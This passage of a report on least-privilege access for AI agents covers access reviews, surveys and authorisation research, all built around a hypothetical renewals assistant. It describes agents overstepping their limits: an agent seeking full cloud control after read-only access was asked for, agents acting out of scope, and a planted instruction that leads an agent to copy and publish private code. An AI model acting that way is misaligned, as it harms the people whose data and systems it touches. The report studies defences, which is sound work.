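The drill should also cover work in progress. Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking access can block future reads but doesn't control copies the agent has already stored. If the agent has submitted a request, the service carrying it out may have to cancel it. Information that has reached a recipient can't be recalled. The team therefore needs to know which requests were pending when it stopped the agent and whether each one went through.

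### Harmful actions that never appear in a test

The renewals assistant could post accurate reminders for a year, ignore every hostile contract in a test, and still be able to rewrite customer records. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may not use its excess access during a normal run. They recommend evaluating both what an agent does and what unauthorised effects it could still have.

An assistant's behaviour can change while its permissions stay the same. The software maker may switch to a new model, or a tool may return an error that never came up in testing. Someone who steals the assistant's token can use its permissions without the model, as the attacks on Vercel and Drift showed.

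It would be a mistake to ignore behaviour, though. Many employees could do serious damage, and companies employ them anyway because they probably won't. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* estimates expected harm by multiplying its probability by its severity and the number of things it could affect. If each step an agent takes has a chance *h* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is

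1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

With a chance of 0.1% per step, this comes to 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. Doubling the number of steps therefore slightly less than doubles the risk under the paper's formula, although the paper says it more than doubles the risk when *h* is small. Better behaviour lowers *h*, and more frequent reviews lower *T*.

Nobody knows *h* very well. The paper acknowledges that harmful actions are rare and that attackers work to make past estimates useless. A rough estimate may be good enough for an action the company can undo, but the company shouldn't rely on one for deleting the production database, especially since the renewals assistant doesn't need that permission.

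## How access reviews work and where they miss agents

Many companies already run access reviews, in which a responsible person looks through existing permissions and decides which ones to keep. A review could remove the renewals assistant's permission to delete the database. But companies built these reviews around employees, and an agent can go through one unnoticed.

### The procedure

Suppose the hypothetical company reviews the Sales department's access every quarter:

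1. The IT team lists the accounts in each system, with their groups and permissions.
2. It assigns each item to a reviewer who should know whether the access is still necessary, usually the employee's manager or the person in charge of the application.
3. The reviewer looks at the evidence, such as the employee's job, the name of the permission and perhaps the date of its last use.
4. The reviewer keeps or removes the access.
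5. Somebody checks in the system itself that the removed access has gone.

The last step matters because a decision may not take effect straight away. Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* explains that Entra removes a user only when the review period ends or an administrator stops the review. If two reviewers disagree, the later answer counts, so a colleague in a hurry could reverse a careful reviewer's denial on the last day. The database token is dangerous enough that it should be handled outside this process.

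Reviews are also a lot of work. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that a large organisation may need hundreds of reviewers to check more than 100,000 permissions, and may not finish one review before the next begins.

### What NIST and auditors ask for

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue of security requirements, two of which deal directly with reviews.

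Under AC-2, an organisation must assign account managers, specify who may use each account and with what privileges, and monitor the accounts, according to STIGViewer's *Account Management*. The organisation must also review accounts at a frequency it chooses, change the passwords of shared accounts when somebody leaves the group, and coordinate account management with staff departures and transfers, according to Open Security Architecture. The examples of account types include service and shared accounts, so an agent's own identity should fall under AC-2.

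AC-6(7) requires the organisation to check periodically that users still need the privileges they hold, and to reassign or remove them where necessary (STIGViewer's *Review of User Privileges*). NIST includes AC-2 in its baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but leaves AC-6(7) out of the low-impact baseline. The broader requirement on least privilege, AC-6, extends to "processes acting on behalf of users" (STIGViewer's *Least Privilege*), which describes the renewals assistant quite well.

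Under NIST's control AC-6(7), organisations decide how often to review privileges and whose to review. Other bodies can set such details for them, as FedRAMP's *Access Control* does for some requirements on cloud services that US agencies use. A company that makes its own choices might satisfy AC-6(7) on paper by reviewing its administrators' privileges once a year and never reviewing an agent's.

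Companies hold access reviews largely because of financial and security audits. Baumer and colleagues list the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate financial reporting, along with the Basel III banking rules and the US health-privacy law HIPAA. A company has to show, for example, that the people who can change its financial accounts still need that access, and it usually does so with a completed review. The Missouri Office of Administration tells state agencies to check each user's level of access, look for inactive or orphaned accounts, and confirm that users have completed any required training. An agency's systems staff, internal auditors or external auditors may do the checking.

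This gives companies a reason to finish reviews, but not necessarily to do them well. Baumer and colleagues note that reviews are usually required only once a year, but some organisations hold them quarterly in case too few reviewers take part.

### How reviewers decide

The best evidence from a real company is a 2021 study in Groll's dissertation (2025), which covers one quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. In that review, 855 people were asked to make 71,464 decisions, an average of 84 each. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, revoked 1.2% and gave no answer on 4.8%.

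The ten experts Baumer and colleagues interviewed estimated that 22.8% of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. If that were true of this company, the reviewers removed at most about one in 19 excessive permissions. The comparison is rough because the experts were not describing this company, but a modest error in their estimate would not explain such a large gap.

Groll says reviewers tend to approve permissions they are unsure about, for two reasons. Someone probably approved the permission before, so there may be a good reason for it. Colleagues also notice a wrong removal much sooner than a wrong approval, so reviewers who want to avoid visible mistakes have an incentive to approve.

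Reviewers may also lack information they need. In Groll's study, a manager marked two employees' permissions for removal because the employees had left the company in the past month. A system administrator who didn't know they had left approved four other permissions for the same two people.

Groll and colleagues found this case with software that estimated how other reviewers would have decided, based on their past choices. Among 34,744 approvals in one large application, it flagged 33, and experts at the companies involved agreed that 30 were mistakes. The researchers had set the software to flag only the most suspicious approvals, so the result doesn't show how many of the rest were wrong. The method would also have little data to work with at a company with three agents.

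### Experiments on the review screen

For *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014), Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people about access reviews and then designed a new screen for conducting them. Their analysis suggested that reviewers need to understand the user's job, the user's access rights and the history of the access policy. In a test with 340 participants, people worked more efficiently with the new screen than with two commercial products in five of seven tasks. They were more accurate in only one task and less accurate in another.

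Baumer and colleagues kept the evidence the same and varied the preselected answer. They asked 102 students to review 160 permissions, half of them excessive, in an invented marketing department. The students had a one-page description of what each team did. One group started with every permission marked "accept", another with every permission marked "reject", and a third with nothing selected.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Permissions revoked, out of 160 | Excessive share of the permissions that remained |
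|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 21.0% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 22.9% |

A perfect reviewer would have revoked 80 permissions and left none that were excessive. Preselecting "reject" made the students revoke more, but they also removed more permissions that people needed, and the quality of the result didn't differ significantly between the groups. Even among decisions where the preselected answer was right, 17.8% of the remaining permissions were still excessive.

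The students spent about eight seconds on each permission. Spending longer didn't generally make them more accurate, although the six who finished within six minutes did much worse than average. One student accepted everything and another rejected everything.

The task was in some ways easier than a real review, because the students had all the information they needed and no colleague would complain if they removed access. They still tended to keep too much of it. In a real review, though, a department head may know things about a team that a one-page description leaves out. Two of the four researchers worked for Nexis, which makes the review software used in the experiment, but the disappointing result on quality does little to promote the product.

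Neither experiment involved agents. They suggest that a better screen can save time, but that companies shouldn't count on it to make reviewers find most of the excess access.

### Why an agent can go unnoticed

The renewals assistant works through a salesperson's account, so it has no separate entry on the company's list of accounts. Her manager sees her name and the All Staff group, and approves the group because every employee belongs to it. That is right for her, but nobody has considered whether the assistant should have access to the same 12 folders. The activity logs may not help either, because they can record the assistant's actions under her name.

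An agent with its own identity would appear on the list, but it may have no obvious reviewer. Employees have managers, and their access gets attention when they join, change roles or leave. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that companies create service accounts, keys and agents outside this process and never certify their access. It recommends reviewing that access on the same cycle as employees' access.

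Three people approved the assistant's connectors, and each could reasonably think another was responsible for the assistant. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argues that the business leader who approved the use should own the outcome, and that the head of security should own both the limits on what the agent can access and how quickly the company can stop it. For the renewals assistant, the natural owner is the head of sales operations.

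Other agents and connectors never reach the list. A Vercel employee connected a Context.ai tool that the company hadn't bought, so a review of purchased software would have missed it. Abandoned projects are another gap. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an Enterprise Management Associates survey, which found that companies had ended or indefinitely paused about 30% of their agent pilots. Many companies had not cleaned up afterwards, although the pilots had credentials and access to production systems.

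Access can also change just after a review. If reviews start every *T* days and removals take effect *v* days after the start, an unwanted permission that appears at a random time lasts on average

*T*/2 + *v* days

If a review starts every 91 days and takes 14 days to complete, access granted by mistake stays in place for about 60 days on average, and 105 at most, before the review is complete. An employee may not open a newly shared folder in that time, but an agent could search it the same day.

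Even a reviewer who finds the assistant in time may see only four scopes, such as "read files" and "post in chat", which look reasonable for software that reads contracts and posts reminders. The list doesn't show that approving those scopes means approving 39 permissions, that "read files" covers 19 folders, or that one of those folders contains a token for the production database.

### What the 2026 surveys can show

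Three recent surveys asked managers about agents and access. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports one published by Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365. Enterprise Management Associates carried out another for the security company Cequence Security. Zorz reports the third in an article that quotes Nandakumara throughout, so Illumio may have commissioned it.

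| Survey | Who answered | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Syskit, September | 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees | 43% had completed a thorough permissions review before deploying AI tools |
| Enterprise Management Associates, reported in September | 202 technology and security leaders | 65% had seen agents act outside their intended scope |
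| Survey reported by Zorz, October | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 84% claimed visibility into how AI accesses data and systems, but 49% could audit every action an agent takes |

The wording of the questions could change what these figures mean. Poireault quotes one of Syskit's questions, which asks to what extent an organisation has had an incident or data exposure "attributable to M365 misconfigurations or over-permissioned access". The resulting 90% includes organisations that only suspected an incident, while 39% had confirmed one.

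Poireault and Mascellino report the other answers but not the questions. In Syskit's 43% figure, a "thorough" review could mean anything from a single sharing report to months of work. The figure covers AI tools such as Copilot as well as agents. It is unclear whether the 43% is a share of all organisations, including the 24% that hadn't deployed or piloted such a tool. If it is, up to 57% of those that had could have done a review.

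The 65% probably includes near misses. Mascellino reports that 29% of organisations were measurably affected by an agent acting out of scope, and that 35.6% caught the problem before it did material harm. These figures add up to about 65%.

If the respondents had been chosen at random, the margins of error would be about 5 percentage points for Syskit's figure, 7 for the 65% and 3 for the October survey. But managers choose whether to answer these surveys, and those who have had trouble with agents may be more interested in answering. A larger sample wouldn't correct for that. The sponsors also sell security products and can decide which questions to ask.

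Comparing answers from the same people is more useful. In Syskit's survey, 91% were confident that they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach, but only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. Enterprise Management Associates found that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least privilege from the start. Some 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, so they probably couldn't be sure what access the unlisted ones had.

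The Cloud Security Alliance has reported that some organisations run agents through shared service accounts. In the Enterprise Management Associates survey, only 3% of respondents said that agents shared or inherited credentials, but another 32.2% required a unique identity for each agent without consistently enforcing the rule, so the true share may well be higher.

None of this shows how often agents misuse access across all companies, or whether reviews prevent it. Syskit could have compared incidents at organisations that did and didn't do a thorough review, but Poireault reports no such comparison.

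### A review record for the renewals assistant

Microsoft recommends giving each agent a named owner and a stated purpose, analysing its combined permissions, and requiring new approval when its work changes materially. OpenAI recommends a fresh review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment. It also advises companies to block a connector's new actions until the responsible person has reviewed them.

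Suppose the hypothetical company follows this advice. Since its last review, somebody has saved the database token in an All Staff folder, and the maker of the customer records connector has added a tool that merges records in bulk. The completed record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Renewals assistant, acting as a salesperson |
| Owner | Head of sales operations, with the sales team lead as deputy |
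| Task | Find contracts that are about to expire, check them against customer records and post reminders |
| Permissions needed | Read the contracts folder, read one type of customer record, post in the renewals channel |
| Reach on 2 November 2026 | 39 permissions: read 19 folders, read and write four types of customer record, post in ten channels, read and delete the production database |
| Worst outcomes | Deleted database, rewritten customer records, confidential files in chat |
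| Changes since 3 August | Database token in an All Staff folder (two more permissions); bulk merge tool (no more permissions, but faster damage) |
| Decision | Revoke the token at once; give the assistant its own identity with three grants after a test on last year's contracts |
| Removal confirmed | Database refused the token on 2 November; drive, customer records and chat refused the assistant's old credentials on 9 November |
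| Expiry | 1 February 2027, unless the owner renews access |
| Earlier review | Any new or changed tool, any group or sharing change that adds permissions, or a new owner, task or model |

The head of sales operations can make one decision about this agent instead of judging 39 separate lines. Baumer and colleagues recommend similar grouping, such as reviewing all the access of someone who has left together. The owner still needs help from whoever runs the database, because a sales manager can't be expected to know what the token does.

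The record's default is to remove any permission beyond the three necessary ones unless the owner can connect it to the task. In the student experiment, preselecting removal led to more mistakes of both kinds, which is another reason to test the change first. Asking for a written reason may not make the owner think. One of the experts described a company that required a note for each permission, and a reviewer there filled every box with question marks.

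A review after every group change would soon exhaust the owner, but software can do most of the checking. If *A* is the set of permissions that the owner has approved and *P* is the agent's reach today, the program computes

new permissions = everything in *P* that is not in *A*

The company can run this check every night and notify the owner only if it returns results. If somebody adds the Sales group to the Planning group while the assistant uses a salesperson's identity, the owner gets a request the next morning instead of an average of 60 days later. Once the assistant has its own identity, the same change gives it no new access, so nobody has to act.

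New tools need a separate review trigger, because a tool such as bulk merge adds no permissions. New connections between agents, such as another agent starting to read the renewals channel, also need one.

An expiry date forces a decision even if none of these triggers works. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. Similarly, Nandakumara describes organisations that plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". However, the assistant could stop working while its owner is on holiday, so the company should warn both the owner and the deputy a couple of weeks before access expires.

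This is manageable for one agent, but with 500, owners could again face long lists and start approving them by habit. Giving each agent an identity with only a few permissions from the start would help more than improving the review form, because owners would have less to review.

### What identity software can do

Microsoft Entra can show reviewers recommendations, collect their decisions and remove denied users when a review ends. The 2024 version of Microsoft's guide describes these reviews as covering people's access to groups and applications. In a review of the Sales group, the reviewer would see the salesperson but not the assistant that uses her access.

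A company that uses Entra, Okta or another identity product should therefore test its access reviews on one real agent before relying on them. For the renewals assistant, the review should go to the head of sales operations and list the folders that "read files" covers, including those the assistant can open through group membership. The tester should then deny one permission, wait for the review to end and use the assistant's old token to try to open a test file that the permission covered. If the file still opens, the product has recorded the denial without removing the access.

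## Limiting an agent's access as tools are added

Access reviews remove permissions that an agent already has. A company can also stop an agent from holding permissions it isn't using, which an attacker could exploit. The agent then has to stop and ask whenever a task needs more access, while one with broad access can finish most tasks without stopping.

Agents tend to gain broad access as tools are added. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) observes that common frameworks for building agents treat giving an agent a tool as authorising what it does with that tool. The renewals assistant could therefore start using the bulk merge tool without anyone approving it.

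### Asking the user

The simplest check is to have a person approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission prompts. The company links this rate to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 were dangerous. Anthropic gives no sample size, time period or breakdown by risk.

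By August the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they do examine some requests. They may have rejected many of those plans as bad programming rather than as dangerous.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of fatigue. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused only about 5%. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would.

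Anthropic says 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a language model that judges each risky action. In Anthropic's March tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic says auto mode isn't a replacement for careful human review of important systems. In one case inside the company, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to set up a role with full control of the cloud account.

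A model that judges an agent's actions can stop some misuse, but the agent keeps all its permissions. In the 17% of misuse cases the model misses, the agent can still do whatever its credentials allow.

### A token for one task

A company can instead give the agent a token that covers one task and expires soon afterwards. Suppose the renewals assistant runs for ten minutes every night:

1. Issue: software outside the language model, called the issuer, receives the task and creates a token for it. The assistant can request access, but the issuer decides what to grant.
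2. Narrow: the issuer limits the token to the contracts folder. If the assistant delegates part of the work, the second agent should get a token that allows even less.
3. Check: for every call, the drive checks that the token is valid and covers both the operation and the folder.
4. Revoke: the token expires, or the issuer cancels it when the task ends.

Parkinson and colleagues note that on GitHub, an application can get a token that is limited to named repositories and permissions and expires after an hour. If a task takes ten minutes, someone could still misuse the token for the remaining 50. To end access sooner, either the service must check whether the issuer has cancelled the token, or a proxy between the agent and the service must be able to refuse calls.

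For the second step, Zhou and Zhang describe tokens that use cryptography to ensure that access can only shrink as one agent passes it to another. This prevents the receiving agent from widening its access, but the original token may still be too broad.

Some services don't offer tokens limited to a single folder. In that case, a proxy can hold the broad credential and give the agent a session token that works only through the proxy. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, regardless of its reasoning. But the proxy becomes a valuable target because it stores the credentials, as Context.ai's servers did.

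### Three ways to work out what a task needs

The issuer still has to decide which permissions the task requires. Three research systems do this at different levels of detail.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works with the permission scopes that services already offer. It compares the operations each scope allows, and treats one scope as broader than another if it allows everything the other does and more. When the agent submits a plan, the software counts the operations each scope allows and picks the set with the lowest total that covers the plan. The user can then allow these scopes once, for the session or permanently.

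The researchers had language models write about 2,600 requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared the permissions MiniScope chose with those chosen by language models asked to pick the smallest sufficient set. The best commercial models matched MiniScope 70% to 83% of the time, and open models matched it 20% to 34% of the time. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time a request took.

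Zhu and colleagues also examined nine connectors offered by ChatGPT and Claude and found that six requested more access than their advertised tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only tools for reading email, but it requested permission to modify and delete it. Its scopes allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

The smallest set of permissions isn't always clear. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions may each be enough for a task even though neither includes the other. MiniScope would choose the one that allows fewer operations, even if those operations are more dangerous.

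*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the details of each tool call an agent makes. A language model writes rules for the user's task, such as allowing messages only to Alice, and can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A conventional program then determines whether the new rules would allow anything the current ones don't. Changes that only narrow access take effect automatically, while any expansion needs approval. A company can have a person review expansions, or it can refuse them all.

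The researchers tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks that include attacks, AgentDojo and ASB. On AgentDojo, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and 6% of rule changes needed approval. On ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that agents remained about as useful as before.

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma and colleagues present PAuth, a system that authorises exact operations. The user signs a written task, such as paying a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. Each bank's language model translates the task into code, and conventional software uses that code to work out which calls to expect. Citi signs the balance it returns, say $1,200, so Chase can check that the agent is paying exactly $300 to the right account. If the agent tries to pay $301, Chase asks the user first.

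The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks with 634 unwanted calls inserted directly, and it stopped them all. In their original wording, 71 of the tasks ran without asking the user. The other 29 left out details or relied on information in a file or message. All 100 ran without asking the user once the researchers had reworded them to include every detail.

| | MiniScope | Progent | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
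| What it limits | Scopes | Tools and the details of calls | Exact calls that the task implies |
| Test | About 2,600 generated requests for ten applications | Two collections of simulated tasks with attacks | 100 tasks and 634 unwanted calls |
| Task success | Not measured | About as useful as before, according to its developers | 100 reworded tasks, or 71 in their original wording, ran without asking |
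| Security result | Smaller permission sets than language models chose | Attack success fell to 1.0% and 3.9% | Stopped all 634 calls until the user approved |

These results don't show which system is safest, because their tests differed. MiniScope's test measured permissions, delay and user effort, but not how often attacks succeeded. MiniScope also isn't designed to stop an attack that stays within a scope the user has granted. Progent was tested against attacks on working agents, while PAuth's test assumed that the agent was already making unwanted calls.

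PAuth's perfect score also depends on people, because when it "blocks" a call, it asks the user whether to allow it. Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command 86.4% of the time. If PAuth's users did the same, about 548 of the 634 unwanted calls would go ahead. This is only a rough illustration, since PAuth asks fewer and more specific questions, and people might well pay closer attention when asked, for example, whether to send $301 to a named account.

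### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a scheme that makes extra access temporary and increasingly expensive. It has five parts:

- The baseline is the small set of permissions that the agent always holds.
- The envelope is the most it can receive without its owner changing the policy.
- A lease is a temporary addition to the baseline that expires automatically.
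- The budget pays for leases by the minute and refills over time.
- The ceiling is a list of combinations that the agent may never hold, whatever its budget.

The suggested weights are 1 for permission to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer, which means changing settings or other people's access. Permissions with higher weights have shorter leases. In the paper's example, a read permission lasts up to 60 minutes and a write permission up to 20.

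The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If *p* is the share of that combination's properties the agent has already held in the session, including those added by the request, then

cost per minute = (sum of the weights of all leased permissions) / (1 − *p*)

The example uses Meta's Rule of Two, which forbids the combination of untrusted text, sensitive data and the power to change things or communicate externally:

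| Properties held | *p* | Multiplier, 1/(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One of three | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two of three | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | Refused |

Suppose a coding agent has read public comments about a program. Reading the program's code then costs 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. If the agent also gets write access to the public repository, it will hold two of the three properties, so the total cost is (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. An agent that takes cost into account would read the code first, get write access only when it has a fix, and return both permissions when it finishes. In the paper's simulation, this used 93 units, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for 20 minutes.

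The formula leaves out a surcharge for repeated requests, which matters in the paper's second example. A hidden instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent leases access to eight private repositories, each using more of its budget than the last, and doesn't have enough left for a ninth. Its owner then receives a single request for access to 22 more, which should look odd because the agent's task is to summarise comments. The ceiling prevents the agent from publishing anything, even after it gives up access to the private repositories, because it might still have their contents in its context.

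But the agent could read private code for between 11 and 18 minutes per repository, long enough to copy a lot of it. The budget limits how much access an agent holds over time, but not the harm it can do in a few seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

The idea of limiting access with a budget is older than AI agents. A 2004 report for the US intelligence community proposed giving employees risk tokens to spend on documents. A language model won't get tired of comparing how many risk tokens each document requires, but it has no natural reason to save them.

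The scheme could also block legitimate work. An attacker could trick an agent into using up its whole budget, and the ceiling would stop an agent from moving private code to a public repository after reading a stranger's comment, even if its owner wanted it to. The scheme is still an untested proposal. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulation to illustrate how it works, and they say the result isn't empirical evidence.

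### Telling a model how powerful its tools are

Elastic least privilege assumes that a model will choose a less powerful tool if it can see the cost. Parkinson and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea in their rerun of the 544 scenarios with three weaker and three more powerful tools. They ran every scenario under five conditions:

- Nothing added: the model saw the ordinary tool descriptions.
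- Response time: each description gave a typical response time, to test the effect of irrelevant information.
- Privilege: each description gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10.
- Instruction: the model was told to prefer the fewest permissions and, after an error, to try again at the same privilege level.
- Both: the model received the privilege information and the instruction.

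Nothing prevented the model from choosing a powerful tool in any condition. The first table shows how often each model did so before trying all the weaker ones:

| Model | Nothing added | Response time | Privilege | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 62.3% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 64.7% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.7% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
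| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 30.7% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 21.7% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 42.5% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Labels with privilege information clearly reduced these choices for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely made them anyway. Labels with response times didn't help, so the improvement came from the privilege information rather than from the extra text.

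However, many models only put off using a powerful tool. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With nothing added, it tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. When given privilege information, it tried all three weaker tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. When also given the instruction, it retried the first weaker tool, which worked.

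The second table shows how often each model completed the task without using a powerful tool at all:

| Model | Nothing added | Response time | Privilege | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 55.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
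| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 6.1% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 19.5% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 49.1% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 15.1% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

By this measure, privilege information alone barely helped most models. Combining it with the instruction worked best for five models, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the instruction alone. Llama-3.1-8B got worse in every other condition, partly because it often called tools that didn't exist.

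The labels were unusually good, since their costs perfectly separated weak tools from powerful ones in every scenario. In a smaller test on two models, replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers preserved most of the benefit. That is encouraging for companies with imperfect labels, but it also suggests that a model may follow an incorrect label. The labels should therefore come from someone the company trusts, because a malicious toolmaker could assign a low cost to a dangerous tool.

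### What each method would leave in place

The renewals assistant needs three of its 39 permissions. The methods would remove different parts of the excess:

| Method | What it would change | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | Ends access between nightly runs | Everything the token covers during a run |
| MiniScope | Removes the scope for writing customer records | Extra folders, record types and channels within the other scopes |
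| Progent | Limits calls to one folder, one record type and one channel | Broad grants that a thief could use without going through Progent |
| PAuth | Requires the user's approval for calls that don't match the task | Access to services that haven't adopted it |
| Elastic least privilege | Charges for extra folders and can refuse record edits | Anything in the baseline, and credentials from outside the issuer |
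| Privilege information | Encourages the assistant to look up records instead of editing them | All 39 permissions |

None of these methods would revoke the database token in the All Staff folder. Progent could stop the assistant from opening that folder, but an employee or another agent could still find the token there.

PAuth would be awkward for this task because it can't predict a value that a language model extracts from a document. If the assistant read an expiry date in a contract and put it in a reminder, the chat service would ask someone to approve the post. The company could avoid the approval request by storing expiry dates in the customer records system, which could sign them.

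Under elastic least privilege, the assistant would read customers' text and private records. Those are two of the three properties, so the multiplier of 3 would apply. Leasing the other 18 folders would use 54 units a minute. With the budget from the paper's example (600 units, refilled at 5 a minute) and no surcharge, the assistant could keep them for about 12 minutes, which is probably long enough to search them all. The owner should leave those folders out of the envelope so that the assistant can't lease them at all.

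The result also depends on how the company labels the chat channel. If it counts posting there as internal, the assistant can do its job, and the ceiling will block permission to edit records. But the outreach agent reads the channel and emails customers, so the company could reasonably count posting there as external. The ceiling would then forbid the combination of permissions the assistant needs for its ordinary work.

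The systems also differ in how they would handle a new tool such as bulk merge. MiniScope would allow it if the user had already granted the scope for writing customer records. Progent would block it until someone approved a rule for it. Elastic least privilege would probably count merging every record the same as editing one, because both are writes to the same resource.

For the renewals assistant, an identity with three fixed grants is simpler than any of these systems, if the drive, records system and chat tool can restrict access that narrowly. If the drive can't limit access to one folder, a proxy with rules like Progent's could. The more elaborate methods suit a coding agent better, because its tasks change every hour.

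### What the limits cost

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge these systems by the attacks they stop and also by their wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope would ask for confirmation on 18% to 60% of them, depending on how cautious the user was. At those rates, 40 employees making ten requests each a day would see a combined 72 to 240 prompts. Answering them at 20 seconds each would take 24 to 80 minutes of staff time a day, and the employees might start approving everything.

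Restrictions can also stop an agent from finishing its work. In the experiment on tool choice, giving Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B both the privilege information and the instruction lowered the share of tasks they completed by about five percentage points. Some companies would accept that drop in exchange for fewer powerful actions, but it would be less acceptable if the unfinished task were an urgent repair.

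Translating a task with PAuth cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 in computing, depending on the model, but every service involved has to pay for its own translation. Each service also has to see the task's text, which may reveal more than the company wants to share.

These approaches are likely to take more work to administer. MiniScope needs an accurate list of the operations each scope allows, which somebody has to update when a service changes. PAuth requires each service to install new software, or the company to run a trusted proxy for it. Elastic least privilege would require the company to set a baseline and an envelope for every agent, and to label every tool that handles untrusted text, handles sensitive data or communicates externally. One wrong label could give an agent a combination of tools that the ceiling was supposed to forbid.
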